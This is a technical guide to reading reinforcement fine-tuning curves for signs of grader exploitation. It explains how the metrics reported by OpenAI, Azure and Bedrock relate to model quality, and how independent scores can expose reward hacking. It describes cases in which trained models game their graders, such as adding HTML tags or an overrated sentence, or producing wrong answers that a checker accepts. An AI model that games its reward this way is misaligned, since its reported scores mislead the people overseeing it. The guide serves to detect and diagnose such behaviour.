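# Reading training curves for signs of grader exploitation in reinforcement fine-tuning

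## Graders, rewards and the curves a fine-tuning job reports

Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) adapts an existing language model to a particular task. The customer supplies a set of prompts and a grader, a rule that gives any answer a numerical score. The service samples several answers to each prompt from the model, scores them with the grader, and adjusts the model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, trains a model to reproduce example answers. RFT suits tasks where people can recognise a good answer more easily than they can write hundreds of them, such as extracting data from documents or finding the relevant passage in case law.

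While a job runs, the service publishes metrics at each training step, which the customer usually reads as curves. The main one is the reward, the average score that the grader gave. If the grader has a weakness, training can push the model towards answers that exploit it, and the reward rises while the answers get no better. Engineers call this grader exploitation, grader hacking or reward hacking.

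Four patterns can point to exploitation: a sudden jump in reward, a reward close to the grader's maximum, scores that stop varying, and component scores of a weighted grader that diverge. Genuine learning can also produce all four if it is fast enough. To tell the two apart, readers need to know what each reported number measures and how much it leaves out.

### Sampling, grading and updating

OpenAI's developer guide *Reinforcement fine-tuning* uses the example of a model that answers questions about the security practices of a fictional company called Copernicus, such as whether it has a dedicated security team. The model must return a `compliant` field, which can be "yes", "no" or "needs review", and an `explanation` field, which briefly justifies that label from the company's written policy.

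Two graders score each answer. A string check compares the label with the reference label and returns 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The explanation goes to a model grader, or judge, which is a second language model working from a scoring prompt. In this case the judge is GPT-4o, and its prompt holds the whole company policy, a reference explanation, and a scale that runs from 0 (wrong, irrelevant or invented) through quarter points to 1 (accurate and fully in line with the policy). A multigrader, a formula that combines several graders, then gives the reward:

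reward = 0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × explanation

A correct label with a worthless explanation earns 0.5, and so does a wrong label with a perfect explanation.

The service samples several answers to each prompt in a batch, the graders score them, and an update adjusts the model's weights to make the higher-scoring answers more likely. These steps repeat until the training data runs out or the customer stops the job. OpenAI describes its update only as a policy gradient, a type of method that raises or lowers an answer's probability according to its reward. Amazon Web Services (AWS) is more specific about Bedrock, its service for hosted models. According to AWS's *Customize a model with reinforcement fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock*, training there uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO).

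GRPO judges each answer against the other answers to the same prompt. For answer number i in such a group, the advantage is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r)

where r_i is the reward of that answer, mean(r) is the average reward in the group, and std(r) is the group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the rewards spread. In words, the advantage is the number of standard deviations by which an answer beats or misses its group's average. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely, and the size of the advantage sets the strength of the push.

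Suppose the model gives four answers to the question about the security team. The first has the right label and a perfect explanation, the second has the right label and a half-good explanation, the third has the wrong label and a half-good explanation, and the fourth gets nothing right. Their rewards are 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. The mean is 0.5 and the standard deviation is about 0.40, so the advantages are +1.26, +0.63, −0.63 and −1.26.

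Only reward differences within the group affect the advantages. If the judge had added 0.1 to all four scores, the reward curve would sit 0.1 higher, but the advantages would be the same. If all four answers earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt at that step. (Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero.) This is probably why OpenAI advises customers against RFT when a model already scores at the grader's absolute minimum or maximum, where there are no differences between answers to learn from.

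### Quality, bias and noise

A precise definition of exploitation needs a way to talk about what is inside a score. Write the reward for a single answer as

r = q + b + e

Here q is the true quality of the answer on the grader's scale, roughly the score a careful expert with plenty of time would give. The bias, b, is what the grader systematically adds or subtracts because of some feature of the answer, so it stays the same if the grader scores that answer again. The noise, e, varies between scorings and averages out to zero. A grader written in ordinary code has no noise. A model judge usually has some, and Microsoft, which sells RFT through Azure, describes model graders as nondeterministic in *Reinforcement fine-tuning*.

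The noise nearly cancels when rewards are averaged over many answers, so any lasting change in the mean reward has to come from a change in mean quality or mean bias. Grader exploitation is a rise in reward caused by increasing bias while quality stays flat or falls. In benign fast learning, reward rises quickly because quality improves.

A customer sees only the reward, r. To use invented numbers, a model might start with a mean quality of 0.50 and a mean bias of 0.05, for a reward of 0.55, and reach a reward of 0.80 after training. Quality may have risen to 0.75 with the bias unchanged, or the bias may have grown to 0.30 with quality unchanged. The reward curve would be the same in both cases. Real runs can also combine the two, and then the useful question is how much of the gain came from each.

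In GRPO, grader bias that applies equally to all the answers to a prompt cancels out and has no effect on training, even if it inflates the reward curve. Training can exploit only bias that differs between answers, because that bias gives some answers an undeserved positive advantage.

The security-review judge could produce such a case. One example in its scoring prompt covers compliance with GDPR, the European data protection law. An answer that also mentions the documentation on the company's Security Portal gets 1.0, while one that says only that the company follows GDPR standards gets 0.75. If the judge applied the example too literally, it might give extra credit for mentioning the portal in answers about encryption or passwords, where it is irrelevant. Some sampled answers would mention the portal by chance and score higher than the rest of their group. The update would make the mention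 more common, and soon every explanation might end with it, though readers would not consider the answers improved.

Simple graders have weaknesses too. The training file in OpenAI's example has three rows, two labeled "yes" and one labeled "needs review", and the test file has the same proportions. A model that always answered "yes" would pass the label check two times out of three on both files. The files are only an illustration, and OpenAI's *Graders* warns against datasets in which one label dominates. This case fits the definition of exploitation awkwardly, since each lucky "yes" is correct. It still counts because the label check is meant to measure the model's ability to read the policy, which has not improved.

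Overfitting is a different failure from exploitation. An overfitted model has learned something particular to the training prompts, such as that the answer to the question about SOC 2 certification is "yes", and the gain does not carry over to other prompts. Services detect overfitting with a validation reward, the same grader's mean score on a fixed set of prompts not used in training. When a model overfits, its training reward rises while its validation reward stalls or falls. Gains from exploitation generally do carry over, because a judge that scores a certain sentence too highly will do so on validation prompts as well. Both rewards can therefore rise together, although Microsoft treats a significant divergence of the reward metrics as a sign of possible reward hacking.

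AWS's work with GSM8K, a public collection of grade-school maths word problems, is probably the best illustration of benign fast learning in the providers' own material. In AWS's *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock with OpenAI-Compatible APIs*, the grader extracts the final number from each answer and gives a score of 1 if it matches the known solution and 0 if it doesn't. The reward on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-20B rose from about 0.56 to between 0.85 and 0.97 by the middle of a 67-step job. In a GSM8K run in AWS's best-practices guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning on Amazon Bedrock*, the validation reward climbed steeply for about 40 steps and then levelled off near 0.88. Comparing a number with an answer key leaves little room for bias, so it is reasonable to attribute most of the rise to quality. This is an inference, because AWS reports no separate measure of quality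 for either run, and a model can reach the right number through wrong reasoning.

### What each service reports

The services report overlapping sets of metrics under different names. Within AWS, Bedrock's job events, Bedrock's console and SageMaker, AWS's platform for training models, each report a different set. The Bedrock console metrics below come from AWS's *Monitor your RFT training job* (2026) and the best-practices guide. The SageMaker metrics come from AWS's *Monitoring RFT training*, which covers fine-tuning Amazon's Nova models.

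| Service | Reward on training prompts | Reward on held-out prompts | Other measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | `train_reward_mean` | `valid_reward_mean` | Training and validation mean for each grader in a multigrader; error rates for each grader; reasoning tokens |
| Azure | `train_reward_mean` | `valid_reward_mean` | Reasoning tokens; an automatic evaluation on validation data at regular intervals |
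| Bedrock, job events | `critic_rewards_mean` | Absent from the example event | `critic_advantages_mean`, `actor_entropy`, `actor_pg_loss`, `actor_grad_norm`, `response_length_mean` |
| Bedrock, console | Reward statistics | Validation reward and accuracy | Reward margin, training loss, policy entropy, gradient norm |
| SageMaker (Nova) | Average reward score; shares of answers with high, medium and low rewards | None during training | Rollout completion rate, number of policy updates |

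OpenAI's event log for a job lists each grader's mean score under `event.data.scores`. In the security-review job, a customer would therefore get one pair of curves for the label check and another for the judged explanation, as well as the weighted total.

Parse errors appear under `event.data.errors`. `train_sample_parse_error_mean` and its validation counterpart measure how often the model's output failed to parse, usually because it was not valid JSON or did not follow the required format. Other fields count references to missing variables, crashes in a customer's Python grader, and failures to get a response from a judge. A failed grading often counts as a zero. OpenAI gives a grade of 0 when a Python grader raises an exception or a judge returns something other than a number. The reward curve can therefore rise just because a model that initially broke the format in one answer out of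 ten learned to follow it.

OpenAI's sample event has a similar unexplained gap. The job has a single grader, yet the overall training reward is 0.422 and that grader's training mean is 0.447. According to the event's token counts, the grader scored 501 answers, while the overall mean fits a total of 510. Nine answers therefore seem to have lowered the overall mean without reaching the grader. They also seem to have lowered it by more than nine zeros would, since nine zeros would give 0.439. The event's error counts are all zero. A customer who compares the top-level curve with a per-grader curve should expect small gaps like this one.

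The names of Bedrock's event fields come from an older reinforcement learning design, in which an "actor" produces answers and a separate "critic" network predicts their reward. `critic_rewards_mean` is the average reward in the batch, and `critic_advantages_mean` is the average advantage. Under the GRPO formula, the advantages in every group add up to zero whatever the grader does, so a customer can learn very little about the grader from the second field. AWS nevertheless interprets a value near zero as a sign that the baseline is well calibrated. The event that AWS prints has a value of 0.014, and this small remainder may come from the way the service averages, for example over tokens instead of whole answers.

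`actor_entropy` measures how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens. At a single position the entropy is −Σ p log p, summed over every possible token, where p is the token's probability. It is zero when the model is certain of the next token. The value in AWS's event is 0.62. If AWS uses natural logarithms, that is slightly less than the entropy of a choice between two equally likely tokens. The grader plays no part in the calculation, and a model can vary its wording a great deal while earning the same score every time.

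Reward margin, in the Bedrock console, is the difference between the rewards of good and bad responses. AWS does not say there how it decides which responses count as good, so the number is easier to follow over time than to interpret on a given day. SageMaker's reward distribution gives the shares of high, medium and low rewards. It is less detailed than a full list of scores, but it can distinguish batches that have the same average. A mean of 0.5, for example, might come from a batch of middling answers or from an even mixture of excellent and useless ones. The rollout completion rate is the percentage of samples that the reward function evaluated.

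### Why the training reward jumps about

Each step uses a different batch of prompts, and some batches are harder than others. OpenAI warns that `train_reward_mean` can fluctuate drastically for this reason and that its values at different steps are not directly comparable. Microsoft likewise considers the trend more important than step-by-step comparison. AWS adds that the score also moves because the model tries different strategies as it trains.

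The size of the effect depends on how many prompts and answers go into a step. With P prompts and K answers to each, the variance of the step's average reward is approximately

(variance between prompts) / P + (variance within prompts) / (P × K)

The first term covers differences in difficulty from prompt to prompt, and the second covers differences among answers to the same prompt, including any noise in the judge. Sampling more answers per prompt shrinks only the second term.

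AWS's GSM8K job shows how noisy a step's mean reward can be. At step 4, it reported a mean reward of 0.4375 and a mean response length of 519.09375 tokens, and both figures fit a step of 32 answers, 14 of them correct. The walkthrough sets the batch size to four prompts, which would mean eight answers to each. If the four prompts were equally difficult, the standard error of the mean reward (its typical distance from the model's real success rate) would be about 0.09. If the model always solved some prompts and never solved others, it would be about 0.25. A swing of 0.1 or 0.2 from one step of this job to the next could therefore come from the draw of prompts alone. With 128 prompts per step, the batch size AWS suggests for most Bedrock jobs, the same calculation gives a standard error between 0.02 and 0.04.

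The validation reward avoids the problem of changing prompts, which is why OpenAI calls it the more stable metric, but it can still be an average over few answers. In OpenAI's example event, the judge scored 501 training answers but only 20 validation answers, so one validation answer going from 0 to 1 would raise `valid_reward_mean` by 0.05.

### What the customer has to compute

Almost all the published curves show averages over a whole batch or validation set. They leave out several quantities that matter for spotting exploitation, so a customer has to calculate these from individual answers and scores.

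Within-prompt variance comes first because GRPO trains on it. For K answers to one prompt, it is the average squared distance of their rewards from the prompt's mean, or the square of the std(r) in the advantage formula. Bedrock's training must compute that standard deviation for every group at every step, yet the job events have no field for it. It can't be inferred from the batch mean. For example, take a pass-or-fail grader and two prompts with four answers each. If two answers pass on each prompt, the mean reward is 0.5 and the within-prompt variance is 0.25. If all four pass on one prompt and none on the other, the mean is still 0.5, but the within-prompt variance is zero, so GRPO gets no training signal from either prompt.

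Per-prompt scores over time are also missing. They show whether a gain is spread across the task or comes from a handful of prompts. Validation prompts are well suited to this because the same ones return at every evaluation. Training prompts may not repeat. For example, AWS's GSM8K job makes a single pass through its data, so each training prompt appears in only one step.

The judge's noise is a third quantity to measure, and it is fairly easy to estimate. OpenAI's API includes a call that runs a grader on one answer, and a customer who repeats that call ten times on the same answer can see how much the score varies. Repeating the call doesn't measure bias, because the bias is the same each time. To estimate bias, the customer needs a quality score that does not depend on the training grader.

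How easily a customer can access individual answers depends on the service. OpenAI attaches an evaluation to every RFT job and, at each validation step, stores the prompts, the model's answers and the grader's outputs. Azure creates a similar evaluation, and the customer sets its frequency and sample count with `eval_interval` and `eval_samples`. Both evaluations cover only validation data. The customer's own Python grader receives every training answer, but it runs without network access on both services, so it cannot send a copy anywhere. On Bedrock, the reward function runs as an AWS Lambda function in the customer's own account. In AWS's example, it receives each conversation with its reference answer and returns a score, so a few more lines of code could log all of that, with a timestamp to place each batch within the run.

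Saved checkpoints, which are copies of the model from partway through training, can supply some of the information missing from the reported curves. A customer can load one, sample as many answers per prompt as the variance calculation needs, and score them with any grader. OpenAI creates a checkpoint at each validation step but keeps only the three with the highest `valid_reward_mean`. Since the training grader produces that number, a job in which the model learned to exploit the grader could keep the checkpoints that exploit it most and lose the sound ones from earlier. Pausing the job saves a snapshot of the model at that step, whatever its reward.

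### Availability in December 2026

OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning platform in stages, according to its *Deprecations* page. Organisations that had never run a fine-tuning job lost the ability to start one on 7 May 2026. Those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost that ability on 2 July. Remaining customers can create new jobs until 6 January 2027.

The closing date for RFT came earlier. OpenAI supports the method only on o4-mini, a small reasoning model, and scheduled that model and customers' fine-tuned versions of it to shut down on 23 October 2026. The Evals platform, which holds the stored answers and grader outputs, was due to become read-only on 31 October and shut down on 30 November. If OpenAI kept to those dates, its customers in December 2026 have about a month left to open fine-tuning jobs, no model on which to run RFT, and no access to the records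 of past runs unless they exported them in time.

Azure runs a separate RFT service with a similar design. In June 2026 Microsoft listed o4-mini as generally available for RFT and GPT-5 as available by invitation only. OpenAI's shutdown dates apply to OpenAI's own API, so whether o4-mini can still be fine-tuned on Azure in December depends on Microsoft's retirement date for the model. Azure automatically pauses any RFT job once its training and grading costs reach $5,000, and the customer can then deploy the latest checkpoint or resume the job.

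As of August 2026, AWS listed three models for RFT on Bedrock: Amazon's Nova 2 Lite, gpt-oss-20B and Alibaba's Qwen3 32B. SageMaker supports more. In March, AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) announced RFT support for open-weight models ranging from a 1.5-billion-parameter distillation of DeepSeek-R1 to gpt-oss-120b. On 2 December, ETV Bharat's *AWS re:Invent 20926* (2026) reported that customers can also tune Ergo, Amazon's new open-weight coding model, in SageMaker, but did not specify which tuning methods Ergo supports.

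## Adding a score that the grader does not control

The same grader produces the training and validation rewards, so an exploit that works on every prompt raises both curves, just as a real improvement would.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model was trained with GRPO against an imperfect checker. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a checker decides whether each answer passes.) On test prompts, the share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Acceptance rose and correctness fell in all five repeats of the run. A customer watching the validation reward would have seen it approach its maximum even though almost every answer was wrong.

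That model was already exploiting the checker before GRPO began, since more than half of its accepted answers were wrong. The experiment is therefore better evidence that an exploit can come to dominate a run unnoticed than that a model that isn't already exploiting its grader will learn to.

### What a gap between the two curves means

To test Microsoft's warning that a significant divergence points to reward hacking and a grader in need of work, split each reward into quality, bias and noise and subtract one from the other:

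training reward − validation reward = (q_train − q_valid) + (b_train − b_valid) + noise

Here q_train and b_train are the mean quality and mean bias on the training batch, and q_valid and b_valid are the same means on the validation prompts. A bias that is equal on both sets cancels out, which leaves only the differences between the sets, and most of those have nothing to do with the grader. Harder validation prompts produce a gap that is present from the first step and stays about the same size, while overfitting produces a gap that grows.

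Exploitation can also open a gap between the training and validation curves when the loophole exists only in the training prompts. *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints* (2026) gives two examples from reasoning tasks, where training accuracy rose drastically while test accuracy stagnated or fluctuated. The loopholes it discusses include hints in the training data that reveal the answer, and questions with so few possible answers that guessing often earns reward. A leaked hint opens a gap only if the validation prompts lack it. If a customer validates on a random slice of the training data, the hint will probably be in both files, and the two curves will again rise together. Validation prompts from a different source are more likely to expose the exploit.

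Small validation sets also produce gaps by chance. With 20 pass-or-fail validation answers and a pass rate near one half, the standard error of the validation reward is about 0.11, so a gap of 0.1 at one step means very little.

Microsoft's rule therefore works for exploits confined to the training prompts but misses exploits of a weak judge that also work on new prompts. A lasting, growing gap means that some of the gain does not carry over to new prompts, and more varied training data may fix this without any change to the grader. If there is no gap, the customer can rule out a loophole confined to the training prompts, but the grader may still be scoring every answer too high.

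### Measuring outside the reward

OpenAI instead recommends evaluating the model with both the model grader and human experts, because a model that has hacked the grader will score well with the grader and badly with the experts. The expert grades are one kind of independent score, meaning a measure of answer quality that plays no part in the reward and does not use the training grader.

Experts have biases as well. But training never rewards the model for pleasing them, so their bias should stay roughly constant from one checkpoint to the next. On a shared scale, this gives

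change in reward − change in independent score ≈ change in the grader's bias

In the invented run from the previous section, reward rose by 0.25. Expert grades that also rose by 0.25 would show real learning, while flat expert grades would mean the whole gain came from grader bias. Subtracting the rise in expert grades from the rise in reward only works when both scores use the same scale. If a judge awards quarter points and an exact-match check awards only 0 or 1, the customer can compare only the directions of the two curves.

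*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tests the comparison under controlled conditions. The researchers gave the training judge a known bias, such as favouring self-praise, and also tracked a clean reward without that bias. In the runs where the model learned to exploit the bias, the biased reward kept climbing after a certain step while the clean one levelled off or fell. Those models also did worse on benchmarks in their own field than models trained with a clean judge. Two settings produced no hacking, which the researchers put down to the model rarely showing the favoured behaviour by chance.

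If the customer computes the independent score on the same validation answers that the grader scored, the three curves can be read together:

| Training reward | Validation reward | Independent score | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Rises | Real improvement, possibly with some added bias |
| Rises | Rises | Flat or falling | Exploitation that works on all prompts |
| Rises | Flat or falling | Flat or falling | Overfitting, or a loophole confined to the training prompts |
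| Rises | Flat or falling | Rises | A grader that fails to credit the improvement, or too few answers |

### A search agent whose reward hid a fall in accuracy

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes a run where only the independent score gave early warning. The model was a small agent that answered questions by searching a document collection, and its reward was a plain sum of five terms. The largest was F1, which measures word overlap between the answer and a reference. A grounding term rewarded answers that matched the retrieved passages, and three penalties discouraged extra tool calls, repeated searches and malformed calls. The model received the grounding reward and kept the penalties low whether or not its answer was right.

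Verma's independent score was exact match on held-out questions, which gives credit only when the answer matches the reference.

| Step | Training score | Held-out exact match | Other observations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | Rising (no figure) | About 26.8% | Grounding improving, searches under control |
| 1,000 | About 0.50 | About 19.9% | Grounding about 88%, about one query |
| 1,302 | Collapse | "Bad" (no figure) | Overlong, truncated answers |
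| 1,416 | Collapse again | "Bad" (no figure) | Recurred after Verma doubled the maximum length |

Exact match had fallen by about 7 points by step 1,000, but the training score did not reflect the drop. Verma writes that reward and accuracy rose together early on and diverged at step 1,302, whereas the timeline shows accuracy already falling between steps 500 and 1,000 and the training score collapsing at step 1,302. The timeline is more specific, and if it is right, the drop in exact match was visible at least 300 steps before the training score collapsed. In explaining the exploit, Verma writes that the agent learned to search a lot, but the timeline records about one query at step 1,000, which is what a penalty on tool calls would encourage.

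When the run collapsed, Verma suspected that the length limit was cutting answers off and doubled it, but the run collapsed again at step 1,416. Verma concluded that the cause was the structure of the reward, which could give points for behaviour even when the answer was wrong. The failed fix is evidence against the length limit as the root cause, but it doesn't establish what the cause was. In a later ablation, a run with the same kind of ungated sum performed worse but did not collapse. The evidence that a summed reward let accuracy slip is therefore stronger than the evidence that it caused the collapse.

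The timeline does not give the number of questions behind the 7-point fall. Verma's early evaluations used about 36 questions per dataset, and the agent's final results cover six datasets. If those numbers apply here, each figure is based on about 216 questions and the fall is 1.7 standard errors, which is only suggestive. With the 500 questions per dataset that Verma adopted later, the fall would be more than six standard errors.

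Two other things could inflate it. Exact match is stricter than F1, so an agent that began wrapping correct answers in extra words would lose exact match while keeping most of its F1. Two of Verma's later evaluations, each with 500 questions per dataset, also scored the same checkpoint at 30.8% and 23.1%. Verma has not settled why, but lists possible differences in the questions, the tool description, the answer extraction and the state of the search index. That 7.7-point difference is larger than the fall in the linear-reward run. An independent score is useful only if the customer keeps the questions, settings and scoring code the same for every checkpoint.

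### Comparing rates of improvement

Ghosh, Nimmaturi and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable GRPO*, propose a number that would show when the held-out score stops keeping up with training. They start from a common shape for reward curves, a rise that slows as it nears a plateau:

R(t) = R∞ − (R∞ − R₀) e^(−λt)

R₀ is the starting reward, R∞ the plateau and λ the rate of approach. If a run follows this curve, then −log(R∞ − R(t)) plotted against the training step is a straight line with slope λ. Ghosh and colleagues fit that slope separately to the training reward and the held-out reward, within a window that slides along the run, and divide:

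ρ = λ_eval / |λ_train|

In a healthy run, the two rewards approach their plateaus at the same rate and ρ is close to 1. If the held-out reward stalls while the training reward keeps rising, ρ falls towards 0, which the paper calls the hacking signature.

Suppose the training reward has a plateau of 0.90 and climbs from 0.50 to 0.70 in 100 steps. Its distance from the plateau halves, from 0.40 to 0.20, so λ_train is log(2)/100, or about 0.0069. Over the same steps, the held-out reward, with a plateau of 0.80, climbs from 0.40 to 0.50. Its distance from the plateau shrinks from 0.40 to 0.30, so λ_eval is about 0.0029. The ratio λ_eval/λ_train is about 0.42, so the held-out reward is approaching its plateau at less than half the rate of the training reward.

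The calculation breaks down near the plateau of 0.90. If ordinary variation between batches lowers the training reward from 0.89 to 0.88, its distance from the plateau doubles from 0.01 to 0.02, which on the logarithmic scale cancels the climb from 0.50 to 0.70. If a lucky batch scores above 0.90, the logarithm is undefined. The training rate in the denominator also shrinks towards zero as the curve flattens. Ghosh and colleagues acknowledge this, treat the late spikes in ρ as numerical artefacts, and rely on the middle of the run. A reward that saturates early therefore leaves few usable steps.

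They did not test the ratio on a run that was exploiting its grader. All their runs trained on GSM8K, with code that checked the final answer against the correct one. The held-out reward came from the same kind of check, so ρ, like the training-validation gap, can miss exploitation that also raises the held-out score. In the experiment where correctness fell to 2.2%, test acceptance rose along with the training reward, so a ratio computed from test acceptance could have looked healthy.

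The runs that ρ did flag look more like false alarms. When trained with four answers per prompt, Nemotron-Mini-4B and DeepSeek-LLM-7B-Chat both showed the hacking signature. Yet the flagged DeepSeek model's first-attempt accuracy on GSM-Plus, a separate set of maths problems, rose from 25.6% to 40.3%. The version trained with 16 answers per prompt, which looked better on the diagnostics, reached only 30.8%. The flagged model also matched or beat the untrained one on first attempts in all eight outside benchmarks. Poor curve fitting may be partly to blame. Ghosh and colleagues recorded held-out reward only every 100 steps, and the curve fitted it poorly for these two models, so the estimated plateaus that ρ depends on were unreliable.

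A customer could put an independent score in the ratio's numerator, which would at least make the ratio relevant to exploitation. But this would require accurate scores at many checkpoints, and plotting the independent score beside the reward gives most of the same information.

### Choosing an independent score

**Exact match to a reference** takes the least compute where answers are short enough to compare by code. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) trained a model on GSM8K but replaced the usual answer check with a small judge, Qwen2.5 1.5B-Instruct. The judge received the correct answer along with the model's response and gave a score from 1 to 5. Its scores rose sharply, while the share of test problems that the model solved on its first attempt peaked early. The model had learned to raise its score by adding extra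 brackets and new HTML tags. The accuracy check exposed this exploitation, which giving the judge the correct answer had not prevented.

A check is independent only if it is not part of the reward. In the Copernicus security-review job, the string check on the label supplies half the reward, so it can't serve as an independent score. It also doesn't evaluate the explanations.

The test prompts need to be ones that the model solves some of the time, so that its score can rise or fall. *VeriGate* (2026) trained a model only on the scores of a process reward model, which grades individual reasoning steps. Those scores rose quickly while the correctness of the model's final answers barely changed. The paper interprets this as reward hacking, which is probably right. However, the test prompts were hard, and correctness also stayed close to zero under ordinary GRPO and under the paper's own method.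 A model that cannot yet do the task would stay near zero whichever grader it was trained on.

**A second judge from another model family** suits open-ended answers, because judges from the same family may share weaknesses. In a run covered in the next section, a held-out benchmark scored by a judge from the training judge's family jumped along with the reward. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses three judges from different families, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. An answer counts as meeting a criterion only if all three agree that it does. The panel scores the same answers with the same rubrics as the training judge, so any gap between the two rewards comes from the judges.

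If a panel credits an answer only when all three judges agree, and each judge independently credits a good answer 90% of the time, the panel credits it only 73% of the time. The panel's score will therefore be below the training reward from the start, so the customer should look for a widening gap. The panel uses the same rubric as the training grader, so it can't detect an exploit of the rubric itself. If the rubric doesn't require explanations to be relevant, all three judges may give credit for the same irrelevant sentence.

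**Expert grades** can catch that kind of exploit, because a person can notice what the scoring instructions left out. They are the slowest and most expensive option, so they are best used on two or three checkpoints, including the model before training. Experts should grade the answers in shuffled order without knowing which checkpoint wrote them, or their expectations may affect the grades. OpenAI wrote that it planned to make grader hacking easier to detect during training, but it is now retiring its graders, so customers have to detect it themselves.

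**A zero-weight grader** would put an independent score inside the job. In the security-review example, the customer could add a third grader to the multigrader and change the formula to

reward = 0.5 × compliant + 0.5 × explanation + 0 × check

The third grader would score every answer without affecting training, but the customer may not see those scores, depending on the service. OpenAI reports a mean for each grader, but its documentation does not specify whether that includes a grader with zero weight. Microsoft documents no per-grader metric for Azure, so a customer would have to run a short job and look in the linked evaluation. If the third grader is a judge, it adds to the cost of the job.

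Azure supports only GPT-4o and o3-mini as judges, both OpenAI models, and its Python graders cannot call an outside model. Microsoft has a grader that can call an outside endpoint, but it is only in private preview, so most customers cannot add a zero-weight judge from another model family. They can still add a text comparison or a Python check with zero weight, and run an outside judge on stored validation answers or on samples from a checkpoint. Bedrock is more flexible, because the customer's own reward function can compute a second score, log it, and return only the first.

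Whichever score the customer picks, they should measure it before training starts. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a test environment that records separately whether an answer passes its tests and whether it is mathematically correct. They found that if as little as 1% of the data in an earlier round of supervised fine-tuning contained reward hacking, the model could learn the habit and return to it during reinforcement learning. Without a baseline, a customer may blame the reinforcement fine-tuning job for a problem the model already had.

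### How many answers to score

For pass-or-fail answers, the standard error of a pass rate p measured on n answers is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

With 50 answers and a pass rate near 0.5, the standard error of the pass rate is about 0.07. The standard error of the difference between two checkpoints is larger by a factor of √2, or about 0.10, because both scores are uncertain. Suppose the independent score drops from 0.56 to 0.44 while the reward is rising. That fall of 0.12 is only 1.2 standard errors, and two equally good checkpoints would differ by at least that much, in either direction, nearly a quarter of the time. With 200 answers per checkpoint, the same fall is about 2.4 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance less than 2% of the time.

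| Answers per checkpoint | Standard error of one score | Standard error of the difference | A fall of 0.12, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.071 | 0.100 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 0.050 | 0.071 | 1.7 |
| 200 | 0.035 | 0.050 | 2.4 |
| 500 | 0.022 | 0.032 | 3.8 |

With 500 questions, the 95% margin is ±4.4 points for a single score, but √2 times larger, about ±6.2 points, for the difference between two scores from separate samples. A 5-point gap between two checkpoints would therefore still be unclear, although Verma infers from the single-score margin that an evaluation of this size can detect it.

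Even with 200 answers per checkpoint, a test that requires a drop of about two standard errors will miss some real declines. If the true drop is 0.12, the test will detect it roughly two times in three. Detecting it four times in five takes about 270 answers per checkpoint.

Using the same prompts at both checkpoints usually helps, because neither checkpoint can then get harder questions by chance. The customer then counts the prompts where the result changed. If 40 of 200 prompts went from pass to fail and 16 went from fail to pass, the net fall is again 0.12. Its standard error is now √(40 + 16 − 24²/200) / 200, or about 0.036, so the fall is 3.3 standard errors instead of 2.4.

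Sampling four answers to each of 50 prompts gives a less precise score than sampling one answer to each of 200 prompts, because answers to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together.

Checking many checkpoints also raises the odds of a false alarm, and picking the best one favours lucky scores. Verma selected a checkpoint that scored 66.7% on TriviaQA in a small evaluation, but it scored 55.6% on 500 questions. A customer who finds a suspicious drop at one checkpoint can test that checkpoint on a fresh set of prompts before stopping the job.

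## When the reward jumps suddenly

Independent scoring takes time and money, so a customer will usually score only a few checkpoints. Those around a sudden jump in reward are an obvious choice. The curve lies almost flat for hundreds of steps, then climbs most of the way to its final value within a small part of the run. Sometimes this happens because the model found a loophole, but a model that has just worked out how to do the task can produce the same curve.

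### Why a new strategy produces a jump

Suppose a share p of the model's answers uses a strategy that earns more reward than the model's ordinary answers do. The strategy might be a sentence that the judge overrates, or a correct method that the model rarely tries. The simplest assumption is that each update multiplies the odds of the strategy, p/(1 − p), by the same factor. Written as a rate of change, this is

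dp/dt = k p(1 − p)

where t is the training step and k is a growth rate that depends on how much extra reward the strategy earns, on the learning rate and on other settings. The factor p is there because training can reinforce a strategy only when the model samples it. The factor 1 − p slows the growth once there are few other answers left to displace. Dividing both sides by p(1 − p) gives

d/dt log(p / (1 − p)) = k

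so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line. With k = 0.02 per step, the odds double about every 35 steps. The share takes about 235 steps to go from 0.001 to 0.1, and about 220 more to go from 0.1 to 0.9.

Suppose ordinary answers earn an average reward of 0.55 and answers that use the strategy earn 0.95 (both numbers are invented).

| Step | Share using the strategy | Log-odds | Mean reward |
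|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.001 | −6.9 | 0.550 |
| 100 | 0.007 | −4.9 | 0.553 |
| 200 | 0.052 | −2.9 | 0.571 |
| 300 | 0.288 | −0.9 | 0.665 |
| 400 | 0.749 | 1.1 | 0.850 |
| 500 | 0.957 | 3.1 | 0.933 |

The reward rises by 0.02 in the first 200 steps, which is within the ordinary variation between batches, and by 0.28 in the next 200. Nothing about the training changed at step 200. The strategy had been spreading at the same rate from the start, but the customer can see it only once it is common enough to noticeably raise the average reward.

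A customer who knew which feature to count could see the strategy spreading earlier, though few customers know this in advance. In a job that samples 1,024 answers per step, about 7 would use the strategy at step 100 and about 53 at step 200. From those two counts, the customer could estimate the slope of the log-odds and predict that half the answers will use the strategy by about step 345. In a job with 32 answers per step, however, the expected count at step 200 is still below two.

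The timing also depends on the strategy's starting share. With k = 0.02, a strategy that starts at a tenth of the share takes off about 115 steps later, and one that the model never samples does not take off at all.

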